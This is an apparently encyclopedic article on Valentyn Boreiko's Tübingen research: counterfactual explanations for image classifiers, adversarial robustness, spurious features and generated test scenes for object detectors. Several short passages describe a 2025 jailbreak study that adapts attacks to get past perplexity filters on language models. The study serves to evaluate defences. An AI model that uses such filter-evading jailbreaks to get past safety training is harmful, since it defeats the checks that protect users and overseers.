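# Valentyn Boreiko: machine learning research at the University of Tübingen

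## Career, research group and collaborators

Valentyn Boreiko is a machine learning researcher who did doctoral research in Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen. Boreiko's papers, nearly all written with others, date from 2022 to 2025 and mostly deal with how trained models go wrong. The first ones explain the decisions of image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. They use visual counterfactual explanations (VCEs), which are realistic pictures made by changing the original as little as possible until the classifier picks a different class. From 2023 the main subject is systematic errors, meaning failures that recur whenever an input has a certain combination of attributes. Boreiko and co-authors looked for these errors in classifiers and then in object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as naming them. A 2025 paper proposes common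 rules for comparing jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it should refuse.

### Education and affiliations

Little is public about Boreiko's years before Tübingen. Boreiko's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has exercises from a deep learning course at IST Austria, a research institute near Vienna, and an implementation of a 2014 paper on sum-product networks, a kind of probabilistic model. These are the earliest visible examples of Boreiko's work in machine learning. The exercises show that Boreiko took the course, but not that Boreiko earned a degree from the institute.

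Boreiko's self-description on the same undated profile is "ML PhD student, working on combining adversarially robust and generative models". An adversarially robust classifier is trained to give the same answer under small worst-case changes to the input, and a generative model produces new images. This description fits the 2022 papers well, particularly *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, which combines the two kinds of model.

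*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) lists the University of Tübingen as every author's affiliation. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2023), which is aimed at automated driving, lists Boreiko's affiliations as the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence first and Tübingen second. The centre belongs to the engineering company Robert Bosch GmbH. It is unclear whether Boreiko was there as an intern, an employee or a company-funded doctoral student. A 2024 preprint continues the same line of work.

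*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) no longer lists Bosch among Boreiko's affiliations. It lists the university and the Tübingen AI Center, a research centre to which Hein also belongs. Public sources do not give Boreiko's degree dates or current post, and the University of Tübingen's online alumni list for Hein's group did not include Boreiko in August 2026.

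### Hein's group and adversarial robustness

Hein holds a chair of machine learning endowed by Bosch. According to the University of Tübingen's *Matthias Hein* page, his research is about the robustness, safety and explainability of machine learning systems, and about the theory behind them. Researchers at the Bosch Center, which is separate from the endowment, write papers with the group. The group is best known for its work on robustness, and most of the tools in Boreiko's papers come from that work.

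A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. It assigns each class a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the most probable class. Because the classifier is a neural network, one can compute a gradient, which measures how fast the probability of a class would change if each number in the image changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to adjust the image.

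Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. The attacker computes the gradient of the log-probability of "cheetah", changes every colour value slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats. An ordinary classifier soon gives a confident wrong answer for the altered picture, which is called an adversarial example, though people often can't see how it differs from the original.

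"A little" needs a definition, and the usual one is a distance. For two images *x* and *y*, the ℓₚ distance is

‖x − y‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum runs over all colour values. The set of all images within a distance ε of the original is a norm ball of radius ε, and the attacker has to stay inside it. The choice of *p* matters more than it may seem to. Take two changes to an image, one that moves a single colour value by 1 and one that moves a hundred values by 0.1 each. Under ℓ₂ both have length 1. Under ℓ₁ the first still has length 1 and the second has length 10, so an attacker on an ℓ₁ budget does better with a few drastic changes. At *p* = 1.5 the second change has length 2.2, roughly, and that intermediate case is the one Boreiko and colleagues chose for their first counterfactuals.

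Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this kind. If a gradient step takes the image outside the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. The standard defence, adversarial training, also uses PGD. For each training image, it runs PGD to find a version inside the ball that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies that version correctly.

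*Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology*, a Tübingen thesis on classifiers for eye disease, reports that robust models had more interpretable gradients than a standard model but lower accuracy. Robustness is also partly specific to the ball used in training. In their 2022 paper, Boreiko and colleagues report results for a robust network trained with ℓ₂ attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It correctly classified 57.9% of untouched images, 45.7% under attacks confined to an ℓ₂ ball of radius 2, and 37.4% under attacks confined to an ℓ1.5 ball of radius 12.5. Briefly training it further against several norms at once raised the last figure to 40.1%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ₂ attacks by about one point and on untouched images by less than half a point.

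A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks it covers. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may do, and what defences are in place. In most computer vision papers, the term has come to mean a norm ball with a chosen *p* and radius. Anyone can compute whether an image lies in such a ball, and if the ball is small enough, a person will almost certainly notice no change. In their 2025 paper, Boreiko and colleagues credit this early agreement with much of the field's progress, because it made results comparable, but they add that it held back work on threat models based on other properties of an image. The second point seems right, since a photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a person but generally lies far outside any such small ball. The problem is worse for text, because a word cannot change by an invisible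 amount, and Boreiko and colleagues try to provide a substitute for the norm ball in the 2025 paper.

Even with an agreed threat model, a weak attack makes a weak defence look good. Hein's group is known partly for its work on this problem. AutoAttack, from a 2020 paper by Francesco Croce and Hein, runs four attacks one after another with no settings to tune. Two are automatic versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, the Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. The Square Attack is useful because some defences only spoil the gradients without removing the weakness. According to the University of Tübingen group's news page, AutoAttack improved on the original evaluation of every model in a test of more than 40 defended models, which in practice means that the models were less robust than they had looked. RobustBench followed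 in 2021 as a public leaderboard of robust models, which can also be downloaded. The jailbreak paper is similarly wary of untested defences and redesigns each attack to get past its proposed filter before drawing any conclusion about the filter.

The group's work on explanation is connected to robustness because searching for a counterfactual is mathematically almost the same as searching for an adversarial example. Both searches start from an image and raise the probability of another class within a limited distance. With an ordinary classifier the search produces meaningless noise, but Boreiko and colleagues illustrate that a robust one reaches high confidence only when visible features of the target class appear, so the result can serve as an explanation. Work on robustness had already produced the classifiers that these explanations need.

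### Collaborators

Who contributed what has to be read from author order and from the co-authors' other work, so the following is partly inference.

Maximilian Augustin is Boreiko's most frequent early co-author. In 2020 Augustin published a paper with Alexander Meinke and Hein on how robustness improves explainability, and the 2022 work on sparse counterfactuals starts from the optimisation problem posed in that paper. Augustin and Boreiko were then joint first authors of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, and both worked on a 2023 study of spurious features, which are cues, such as watermarks, that appear with a class in the training data but are not part of the object. Augustin left the group in 2025 for the French company Mistral AI, according to the University of Tübingen.

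Croce's contribution is the easiest to trace. The extra training against several norms, mentioned above, comes from a 2022 paper by Croce and Hein. The sparse counterfactuals paper uses the resulting network for most of its pictures, and Croce's automatic version of PGD wherever it applies. Croce also co-authored the diffusion paper, later won two prizes for the doctoral thesis, and left in 2023. By August 2026 Croce was an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland.

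Philipp Berens, also at Tübingen, was fourth author on the sparse counterfactuals paper. Boreiko co-authored two more papers, from 2022 and 2023, that apply counterfactuals to retinal images.

Yannic Neuhaus came to the group as a master's student and stayed for a doctorate. Neuhaus was first author of the spurious features study, written with Augustin, Boreiko and Hein. The study produced Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that other researchers can use to check whether their classifiers rely on the wrong cues.

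Boreiko's work on systematic errors came through Jan Hendrik Metzen of the Bosch Center. Boreiko co-authored a study, led by Metzen, that used a single image generator to make test pictures and search for rare groups of images on which classifiers fail. This method was too coarse for object detectors, because a text prompt does not reliably fix the angle or position of a car, so Boreiko and colleagues replaced the single generator with a chain of several. Metzen had already published with Hein on adversarial attacks in 2021, and in August 2026 the group's page still listed a doctoral student from the Bosch Center under their joint supervision.

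Most of Boreiko's co-authors on the 2025 jailbreak paper were new. Alexander Panfilov contributed equally with Boreiko. Panfilov and Jonas Geiping worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, while Vaclav Voracek, like Boreiko, came from Hein's group. The Tübingen AI Center was the only affiliation all five authors shared. Voracek's earlier papers are on provable robustness, which aims to guarantee mathematically that no change to the input within a given ball can alter the answer.

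Geiping had experience with attacks on language models. In 2023 Geiping had co-authored a study, with Neel Jain as first author, of filters that reject text with unusually high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The study reported low success rates for attacks adapted to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue in their paper that this result gave a false sense of security, because stronger adapted attacks do get through. Geiping was still in Tübingen in August 2026, leading a research group at the same two institutes, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), a press briefing transcript.

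Two former members of Hein's group, Maksym Andriushchenko and Croce, contributed to the paper from outside. They developed its most effective attack with Nicolas Flammarion, and Andriushchenko, once a master's student in the group, also advised on adapting it to the perplexity limit. The three had worked with Hein on the Square Attack, a 2020 attack on image classifiers. The German Research Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded the work, and two further programmes supported Panfilov.

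### Publications

The CSAuthors database has eleven entries under *Valentyn Boreiko*. One work appears twice, first as an October 2024 preprint and then under a new title at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The entries for the computer vision conference ICCV may include workshop papers as well as main conference papers.

**2022**
- *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*: GCPR, the German pattern recognition conference, Konstanz, September
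- *Visual Explanations for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy from Retinal Fundus Images*: MICCAI, a medical imaging conference
- *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*: NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference

**2023**
- *Spurious Features Everywhere*: ICCV
- *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*: ICCV
- *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*: ICCV
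- *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*: preprint

**2024**
- *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*: preprint
- *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*: preprint, the first version of the ICML jailbreak paper

**2025**
- *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*: ICML, Vancouver
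- *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*: ICML, Vancouver

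## Visual counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. For an image classifier, it can be a picture, called a visual counterfactual explanation (VCE). If a classifier labels a photograph "horse", a VCE might be the same photograph with black and white stripes added to the animal, so that the classifier labels it "zebra".

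Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) set three conditions for a counterfactual image in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. It must be valid, meaning that the classifier gives the chosen class a high probability. It must be realistic, meaning as close as possible to a natural image. It must also stay close to the original, changing only what the new class requires, so that the background, for instance, stays the same.

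A visual counterfactual has to be realistic as a picture of the new class, which is a stricter requirement than looking natural. A photograph of a horse with invisible noise added can get the label "zebra" with high confidence while staying close to the original and looking perfectly natural. It is an adversarial example, and it explains nothing because it still shows a horse. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) base their tests in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* on this distinction. They use other classifiers to judge whether a picture belongs to the new class, since people can't inspect thousands of pictures.

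An ordinary classifier's output depends on many faint patterns that people don't notice. Adding these patterns changes an image far less than painting stripes, so the search for a VCE ends in an adversarial example. Adversarial training weakens the classifier's response to such patterns. Boreiko and colleagues say that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, when they introduced counterfactual explanations, had already noted that searching for a counterfactual is equivalent to searching for an adversarial example. This caused them no problems because their data had very few dimensions.

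### Sparse counterfactuals

For their sparse VCEs, Boreiko and colleagues worked directly on the pixels and used only the classifier, so that the result would show its behaviour "without the influence of an auxiliary model". Given an original image *x*₀ and a target class *k*, they look for the image *x* that solves

maximise log p(*k* | *x*), subject to ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ₚ ≤ ε and every colour value between 0 and 1.

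Wachter and colleagues had instead minimised a loss plus λ times the distance. The weight λ has no direct meaning, whereas ε is a limit on the distance that a user can raise gradually while watching the image change.

Earlier work on robust classifiers had used *p* = 2. On ImageNet this spread the changes over the whole picture, including parts unrelated to the object. With *p* = 1 the changes became too sparse, and in a picture of a dung beetle single pixels took on unnatural, extreme colours. *p* = 1.5 is a compromise. As the earlier comparison of one large change with a hundred small ones showed, the ℓ1.5 norm of scattered changes is larger than their ℓ₂ norm but far smaller than their ℓ₁ norm, so using it discourages background changes without ruling them out.

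This choice created a computational problem, because no efficient way exists to carry out PGD's return to the nearest point of an ℓ1.5 ball. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an older optimisation method, avoids the problem by never leaving the ball. At each iteration it takes the gradient, finds the point *s* of the allowed set that lies furthest in the gradient's direction, and moves part of the way there:

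*x*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)*x*ₖ + γₖ*s*ₖ

Here *k* counts iterations. A weighted average of two points in the allowed set also lies in the set, so the result needs no correction. Boreiko and colleagues prove a formula for *s* that respects the limits of 0 and 1 on colour values. Previous attacks ignored these limits and clipped the result. Until a colour value reaches its limit, the formula changes it in proportion to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1). That power is 1 for ℓ₂ and 2 for ℓ1.5. If one colour value has a gradient three times as large as another's, the formula changes it three times as much under ℓ₂ and nine times as much under ℓ1.5, which is why ℓ1.5 produces sparser changes.

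The "Auto" in Auto-Frank-Wolfe refers to the step size, γₖ = M/(2 + √k), where the algorithm adjusts M (at most 2) as it runs. Fixed step-size schedules need tuning for each number of iterations. In the ImageNet comparison, the automatic version did best at 75 iterations, the number used for all the VCEs, and second best at 25 and 125.

Boreiko and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images; lower scores are better. A method that changes nothing would score very well on ordinary test images, so they averaged the score on those images with the score on unusual images that need substantial changes to resemble a normal member of the class. The average was 14.8 for ℓ1.5, 15.5 for ℓ₂ and 22.6 for ℓ₁. The small lead of ℓ1.5 over ℓ₂ depends on the network. On the robust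 network before its extra training against several norms, ℓ₂ scored slightly better, with 15.6 against 16.4 for ℓ1.5.

They also asked 18 machine learning researchers, none of whom worked on VCEs, to judge pictures made from 94 images. The participants rated 38.2% of the ℓ1.5 pictures as realistic, against 33.8% for ℓ₂ and 23.5% for ℓ₁. They found the changes subtle but understandable in 49.1%, 41.5% and 34.7% of the pictures, respectively. ℓ1.5 and ℓ₂ were nearly equal at adding meaningful features of the target class, at 63.1% and 64.0%. No method could turn a paddle into a bearskin hat within the permitted amount of change, whichever norm was used. The pictures were useful for debugging, since text resembling a watermark kept appearing when the target was a "granny smith" apple.

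### Diffusion counterfactuals

Sparse VCEs work only for robust classifiers, which are less accurate than the models people want explained. Their realism also comes entirely from the classifier. Augustin and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step, to make the images realistic. Starting from pure noise, a diffusion model produces a new picture. For a VCE, they add noise to the original photograph up to step 100 of a 200-step schedule and denoise from there, which keeps the rough layout but lets the details change. The diffusion model was not trained on class labels, so a classifier has to provide information about the target class.

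At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image. It also supplies an estimate of the finished, noise-free picture. The classifier receives this estimate, because it has never learned to read noisy images. The algorithm then computes how to raise the target class's log-probability and how to reduce the ℓ₁ distance from the original, and combines the two:

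*g* = 0.1 × (classifier gradient ÷ its length) − 0.15 × (distance gradient ÷ its length)

It multiplies *g* by the length of the predicted mean and by the diffusion model's predicted variance, and adds the result to the mean. Raw gradients vary enormously in length between images and classifiers. Dividing each gradient by its length gives the weights 0.1 and 0.15 the same influence across images and classifiers, and Augustin and colleagues kept these weights fixed. Their comparison method, Blended Diffusion, an image editor that Omri Avrahami and colleagues published in 2022, needed different settings for each image when adapted to this task.

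For the new FID test, Augustin and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two halves, turned pictures from each half into pictures of similar classes in the other, and compared the altered pictures with real pictures of the new classes. Unchanged photographs scored 41.5. A separate group of 20 researchers rated 44 VCEs.

| | Diffusion VCE | Sparse VCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
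| Mean confidence in target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| ℓ1.5 distance from original | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| Rated meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Rated realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Rated subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Diffusion VCEs had the best FID but changed the image about twice as much as sparse VCEs. Blended Diffusion had the worst FID, yet people clearly rated its images the most realistic. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call a picture realistic whether or not it showed the target class. When Blended Diffusion was used to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it barely altered the photograph, and 80% of participants found the result realistic while only 20% found it meaningful. This explanation is plausible, and it again involves the ambiguity of "realism", but it doesn't explain the diffusion VCEs' own low score of 34.7%. The comparison is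 also slightly unfair to the sparse method, which ran with a radius of 150 instead of the earlier 50, so the 25.6 in the table is not comparable with the 14.8 reported before.

All of these figures come from a robust classifier. The method's main claimed advantage is that it can explain ordinary classifiers, for which the paper gives example pictures.

### The cone projection

With an ordinary classifier, even guided denoising produces tiny changes that resemble an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore add a robust classifier with gradient *w* to the classifier under study, which has gradient *v*. The directions within 30° of *v* form a cone. If *w* lies inside the cone, the algorithm uses *w*. Otherwise it uses ⟨*u*, *w*⟩*u*, where *u* is the unit vector on the edge of the cone, on the side towards *w*, and the angle brackets denote the inner product.

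In two dimensions, suppose the studied classifier's gradient is *v* = (1, 0) and the helper's is the perpendicular vector *w* = (0, 1). Then *u* = (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (0.87, 0.5). The inner product of *u* and *w* is 0.5, so projecting *w* onto *u* gives (0.43, 0.25), and dividing by its length gives (0.87, 0.5) again. This step lies 30° from *v* and 60° from *w*.

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that the resulting pictures mostly reflect the helper. They measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images. It exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the projection is active almost all the time. They also compared the pictures with ones made from the helper alone, and judged the influence of the classifier under study to be marginal. If they are right, a VCE of this kind does not explain that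 classifier.

Väth and colleagues found the most striking evidence for this by generating explanations for a network with random weights. The random network assigned none of the resulting pictures to the target class, but five other classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of them to it. Those shares fell to 4% or less when the cone projection was switched off, so the class features must have come from the helper. The random network's gradient probably acted as noise, which the diffusion model removed, leaving the helper's contribution visible.

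Augustin and colleagues partly anticipated this worry, stating that for any cone angle below 90° the projected gradient is "always an ascent direction" for the classifier under study, meaning that a small enough step along it raises the target class's score. This is false in general for the formula as printed. Let θ be the angle between the gradients and α the cone's angle. When θ is larger than α, the factor ⟨*u*, *w*⟩ equals the length of *w* times cos(θ − α), which is negative once θ exceeds 90° + α, or 120° for α = 30°. If θ is 130°, the factor is cos 100°, or −0.17 for a *w* of length 1, so the step points along −*u*. Normalizing it gives (−0.87, −0.5), which is 150° away from *v*, and a small step in that direction lowers the score. A true projection onto the cone would give zero in this case.

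This flaw is probably rare in practice. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always within about half a degree of a right angle. At such angles the claim holds, and the step raises the studied classifier's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

But this doesn't answer the objection, because a step can raise one network's score while another network determines what people see in the picture. Augustin and colleagues' tests with different cone angles also support the objection. At 15° or less, the pictures often lacked class features, which appeared reliably only from 30°, as the helper's share grew.

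However, there is some evidence that the pictures depend on the classifier under study and not only on the robust helper. Augustin and colleagues swapped in three different robust helpers, and the pictures for a given classifier varied about as much as they did between random seeds, though helpers trained against the same kinds of attack might have similar effects anyway. The "granny smith" case is stronger evidence. The usual helper produces text when it is the classifier under study, but the text disappeared from the pictures for two ordinary classifiers, ConvNeXt and Swin.

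Dropping the projection does not solve the problem either. In tests by Väth and colleagues, the share of ConvNeXt's pictures that Swin also assigned to the target class fell from 54% to 20% without it, so most of them were adversarial examples. They recommend discarding every picture that the studied classifier does not assign to the target class. This would have removed all the random network's pictures, but it would keep any picture that the helper shaped and the studied classifier happens to accept, which is the more worrying case. It seems safest to treat a diffusion VCE of an ordinary classifier as a hypothesis about what the classifier responds to, and to test it on real images.

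Farid and colleagues replace the helper classifier with a filter. It keeps only the parts of the studied classifier's gradient that roughly agree with their diffusion model, which has learned about classes, and sets the rest to zero. On an ordinary ResNet-50, this lowered FID from 23.9 to 14.0 and changed the classifier's prediction about as often (83.1% of the time against 84.0%). It also changed the image nearly twice as much in ℓ₁ distance. The method has no second classifier that adds features, but the filter could still hide a feature that the studied classifier uses if the diffusion model does not connect it with the class.

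### Retinal images

Boreiko and Berens's group applied both methods to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors look for it in fundus photographs, colour pictures of the back of the eye. *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2022) was motivated by two problems with existing methods. Maps of the pixels that influence a decision often missed the diseased areas, and robust classifiers lost too much accuracy for clinical use.

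They combined an ordinary and a robust classifier and generated sparse counterfactuals from the pair. The ℓ₄ norm produced the most realistic ones. It spreads changes out, so an eightfold difference in gradient becomes only a twofold difference in change. However, when generating a healthy version of a diseased eye, the method tended to cover the lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels instead of restoring the background colour.

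In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023) used diffusion with the cone projection at 30°. They trained and tested their models on 92,745 fundus photographs from 27,926 people. The ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate at separating diseased eyes from healthy or mildly affected ones, and the robust one was 90.0% accurate. When accuracy was averaged over the two classes, so that the many healthy eyes did not dominate, the gap was wider, at 80.7% against 74.4%.

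Six ophthalmologists and four AI experts then tried to spot the generated image among three, with up to 20 seconds to look. Each answered 80 questions, half with a sparse counterfactual and half with a diffusion one. They identified the diffusion images 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of the sparse images, and AI experts 80.6%. Two of the AI experts had co-written the paper, but familiarity with the method should, if anything, have made detection easier.

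Other results were weaker. At the chosen settings, 14.0% of attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy failed to change the classifier's prediction, compared with 1.4% in the other direction. With a classifier for five stages of the disease, the method produced convincing mild and moderate cases but not the two most serious stages, for which training images were scarce. Ilanchezian and colleagues also tried optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina's layers in cross-section. The ophthalmologists identified the generated scans more often than chance for every class, including 66.7% of those meant to look healthy. In these, the method had filled in cavities with plausible tissue but had not corrected the thickness of the layers.

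A picture can be indistinguishable from a real photograph without being faithful to the classifier, and the confounding objection applies here too. The diffusion model added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy eyes when only the ordinary classifier guided it, and clear lesions once the robust classifier was also used. Removing lesions worked even with the ordinary classifier, so the doubt mainly concerns pictures that add disease.

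The published version (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025, in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*) adds a check of medical content, in which experts could classify the generated fundus images as accurately as real ones. It also emphasizes teaching clinicians and patients more than explaining the classifier. For teaching, the lesions must depict the disease correctly, and which network generated them matters much less.

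## Spurious features and systematic errors in vision models

A model can make systematic errors by relying on a wrong cue, or spurious feature. For example, a classifier that mistakes bird feeders for hummingbirds will repeatedly fail on pictures of feeders without birds. Systematic errors can also have causes that nobody has found. A spurious feature can go unnoticed for years if the test photographs of a class usually contain it too.

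### The granny smith watermark

Boreiko and colleagues' sparse VCEs for the class "granny smith" contained text, although almost none of the training images for that class do. They suspected that watermarks were the cause and checked the images by hand. They found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 images, 53 of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contain watermarked images, but apparently not such a large share with a single kind of watermark.

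They then added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test images of every class. The robust network had recognised one bell pepper with 95% confidence, but with the watermark it classified the image as a granny smith with 65% confidence. The table gives the results for three networks with and without the watermark. Precision is the share of images classified as "granny smith" that actually show one.

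| | Accuracy, all classes | Granny smith precision |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% |

Some of this is ordinary image damage, since the watermark's lines also resemble a bow or a safety pin. The percentages fit a test set of 30 images per class. If so, EfficientNet-B7 made roughly 750 more errors with the watermark, which is less than one extra false positive for the average class, compared with ten for "Granny smith". The watermark does seem to make the model misclassify images as that class in particular, but the effect is weak, at ten images out of nearly 30,000.

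VCEs exposed two more cues of this kind. When Boreiko and colleagues turned an image of a coral reef into a "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but when the target was "white shark", a grid appeared. Many training photographs of white sharks show the cage that protects the diver. For "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up to the camera, human fingers and faces appeared. Finding these cues depended on someone noticing a strange picture and then looking through the training images.

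### Spurious ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes systematically for *harmful* spurious features, meaning those that trigger the class even when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder triggers "hummingbird". Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set has few pictures of feeders without birds. Other features are common to two classes, such as water jets, which appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains. They appear more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat".

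The method starts from the logit, the score a network gives a class before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the training images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the weighted features vary most. This splits the logit of class *k* into separate contributions:

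*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ αₗ(*x*) + constant

Here αₗ(*x*) is the amount that component *l* adds to the score for image *x*. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images. One component for "hummingbird" picked out the 15% of images with a visible feeder.

To see what a component responds to, they started from a plain grey image and changed it within an ℓ₂ ball of radius 30 to maximize αₗ. This requires a robust network for the same reason sparse VCEs do, so they used the same network. For each class, they made these images for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten images that the network assigned to the class most confidently. If an image shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

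A machine learning researcher then judged the ten components for each class using the generated picture, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heat maps of where each component was active. A component counted as spurious only if all three indicated that it responded to something other than the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and kept 322, spread over 233 classes.

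For confirmation, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for ones with the cue but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. A classifier's score for a class is the chance that it assigns a higher probability of that class to a random real example than to a random photograph with only the cue. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

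The average over the 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust network and 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary network. ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.910 when it was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are separate classes. A very large model with 89.8% accuracy on ImageNet still averaged only 0.919. Because networks of very different designs share these weaknesses, Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set more than the classifiers.

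The scores are somewhat unfair to some models. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four chosen classifiers misclassified it. The robust network was one of the four and also supplied the components used to find the photographs. But a second robust network, which played no part in the selection, scored 0.651, so selection alone does not explain the low figure.

Their remedy, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the logit whenever that contribution is positive:

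new *f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*ₖ(*x*) − Σ max(αₗ(*x*), 0), summed over the spurious components of class *k*

For another network, the method finds the feature direction that varies most closely with αₗ over the training images, and trims that instead. SpuFix raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on spurious cues, such as "hockey puck" for test images from which cropping had removed the puck. Stronger models gained much less, for example from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L, with no loss of accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model, which is reasonable given how little accuracy is lost, but it can only remove cues that somebody has already found.

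### SCROD

Neuhaus and colleagues could confirm their findings with real photographs because pictures of empty bird feeders are easy to find online. Pictures of a particular type and colour of car, at a particular angle and distance, on a foggy beach are much rarer, but an object detector in a car may still encounter that combination. Boreiko therefore worked with Metzen at Bosch to generate the test images.

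The name SCROD stands for Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect. The pipeline of Boreiko and colleagues works as follows:

1. A segmentation model cuts a car out of a real side-view photograph.
2. An edge detector extracts the car's outlines, and an image generator draws a new car along those outlines in the colour given by a text prompt. The segmentation model cuts out this new car.
3. Zero-1-to-3, a generator that predicts how an object looks from another side, turns the car by a chosen angle. It needs only the one view and no 3D model. Another network sharpens the result.
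4. Ordinary image processing shrinks the car and moves it to the chosen place.
5. The background stays a plain colour, or a further generator fills it in from a prompt such as "sports car is driving on snowy street".

The last step needed a custom model because existing models for filling in missing parts of a picture tended to extend the car beyond its outline, turning it into a larger vehicle. Boreiko and colleagues adapted one of these models using 19,721 photographs, mostly of street scenes and everyday objects, in which they kept the objects and masked the rest. Producing one picture takes about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

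They then changed one attribute at a time and generated 16 versions of each picture from different random seeds. The detector FCOS labelled a purple coupe on a foggy street "suitcase" in all 16 pictures when the car was turned to −80°, close to an end-on view, but "car" in all 16 at −70°. It labelled a purple SUV on a beach "bus" in all 16 pictures, but "car" in 13 of 16 when the SUV was shown larger. A test set of ordinary photographs would rarely reveal a failure that disappears when the car is turned by ten degrees.

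### BEV2EGO

SCROD shows one car in the middle of the picture, and its background model sometimes puts that car on a tree or the sea. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen removed both limits with BEV2EGO ("bird's-eye view to ego view") in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024). The user draws a plan of the road and cars from above, and BEV2EGO turns it into the view from the driver's seat.

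The method uses a pinhole camera projection. A point that lies *X* to the right of the camera, *Y* above it and *Z* ahead of it appears in the picture at (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*), where *f* is the focal length. A car twice as far away therefore appears half as tall. Because the cars are flat pictures rather than 3D models, the method must also work out which side of each car to show.

The side of a car that the camera sees depends on the car's position as well as its rotation. If a car straight ahead is turned by 45°, the camera sees it at 45°. If it then moves to the right without turning until it lies 45° off the camera's axis, the camera sees it at 90°. BEV2EGO calculates this corrected angle and passes it to the rotation model. For the background, Boreiko and colleagues combined the standard filling-in model with one that also receives the outline of the road. In a comparison of four methods,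 this combination was best at keeping the cars' outlines and producing a proper road.

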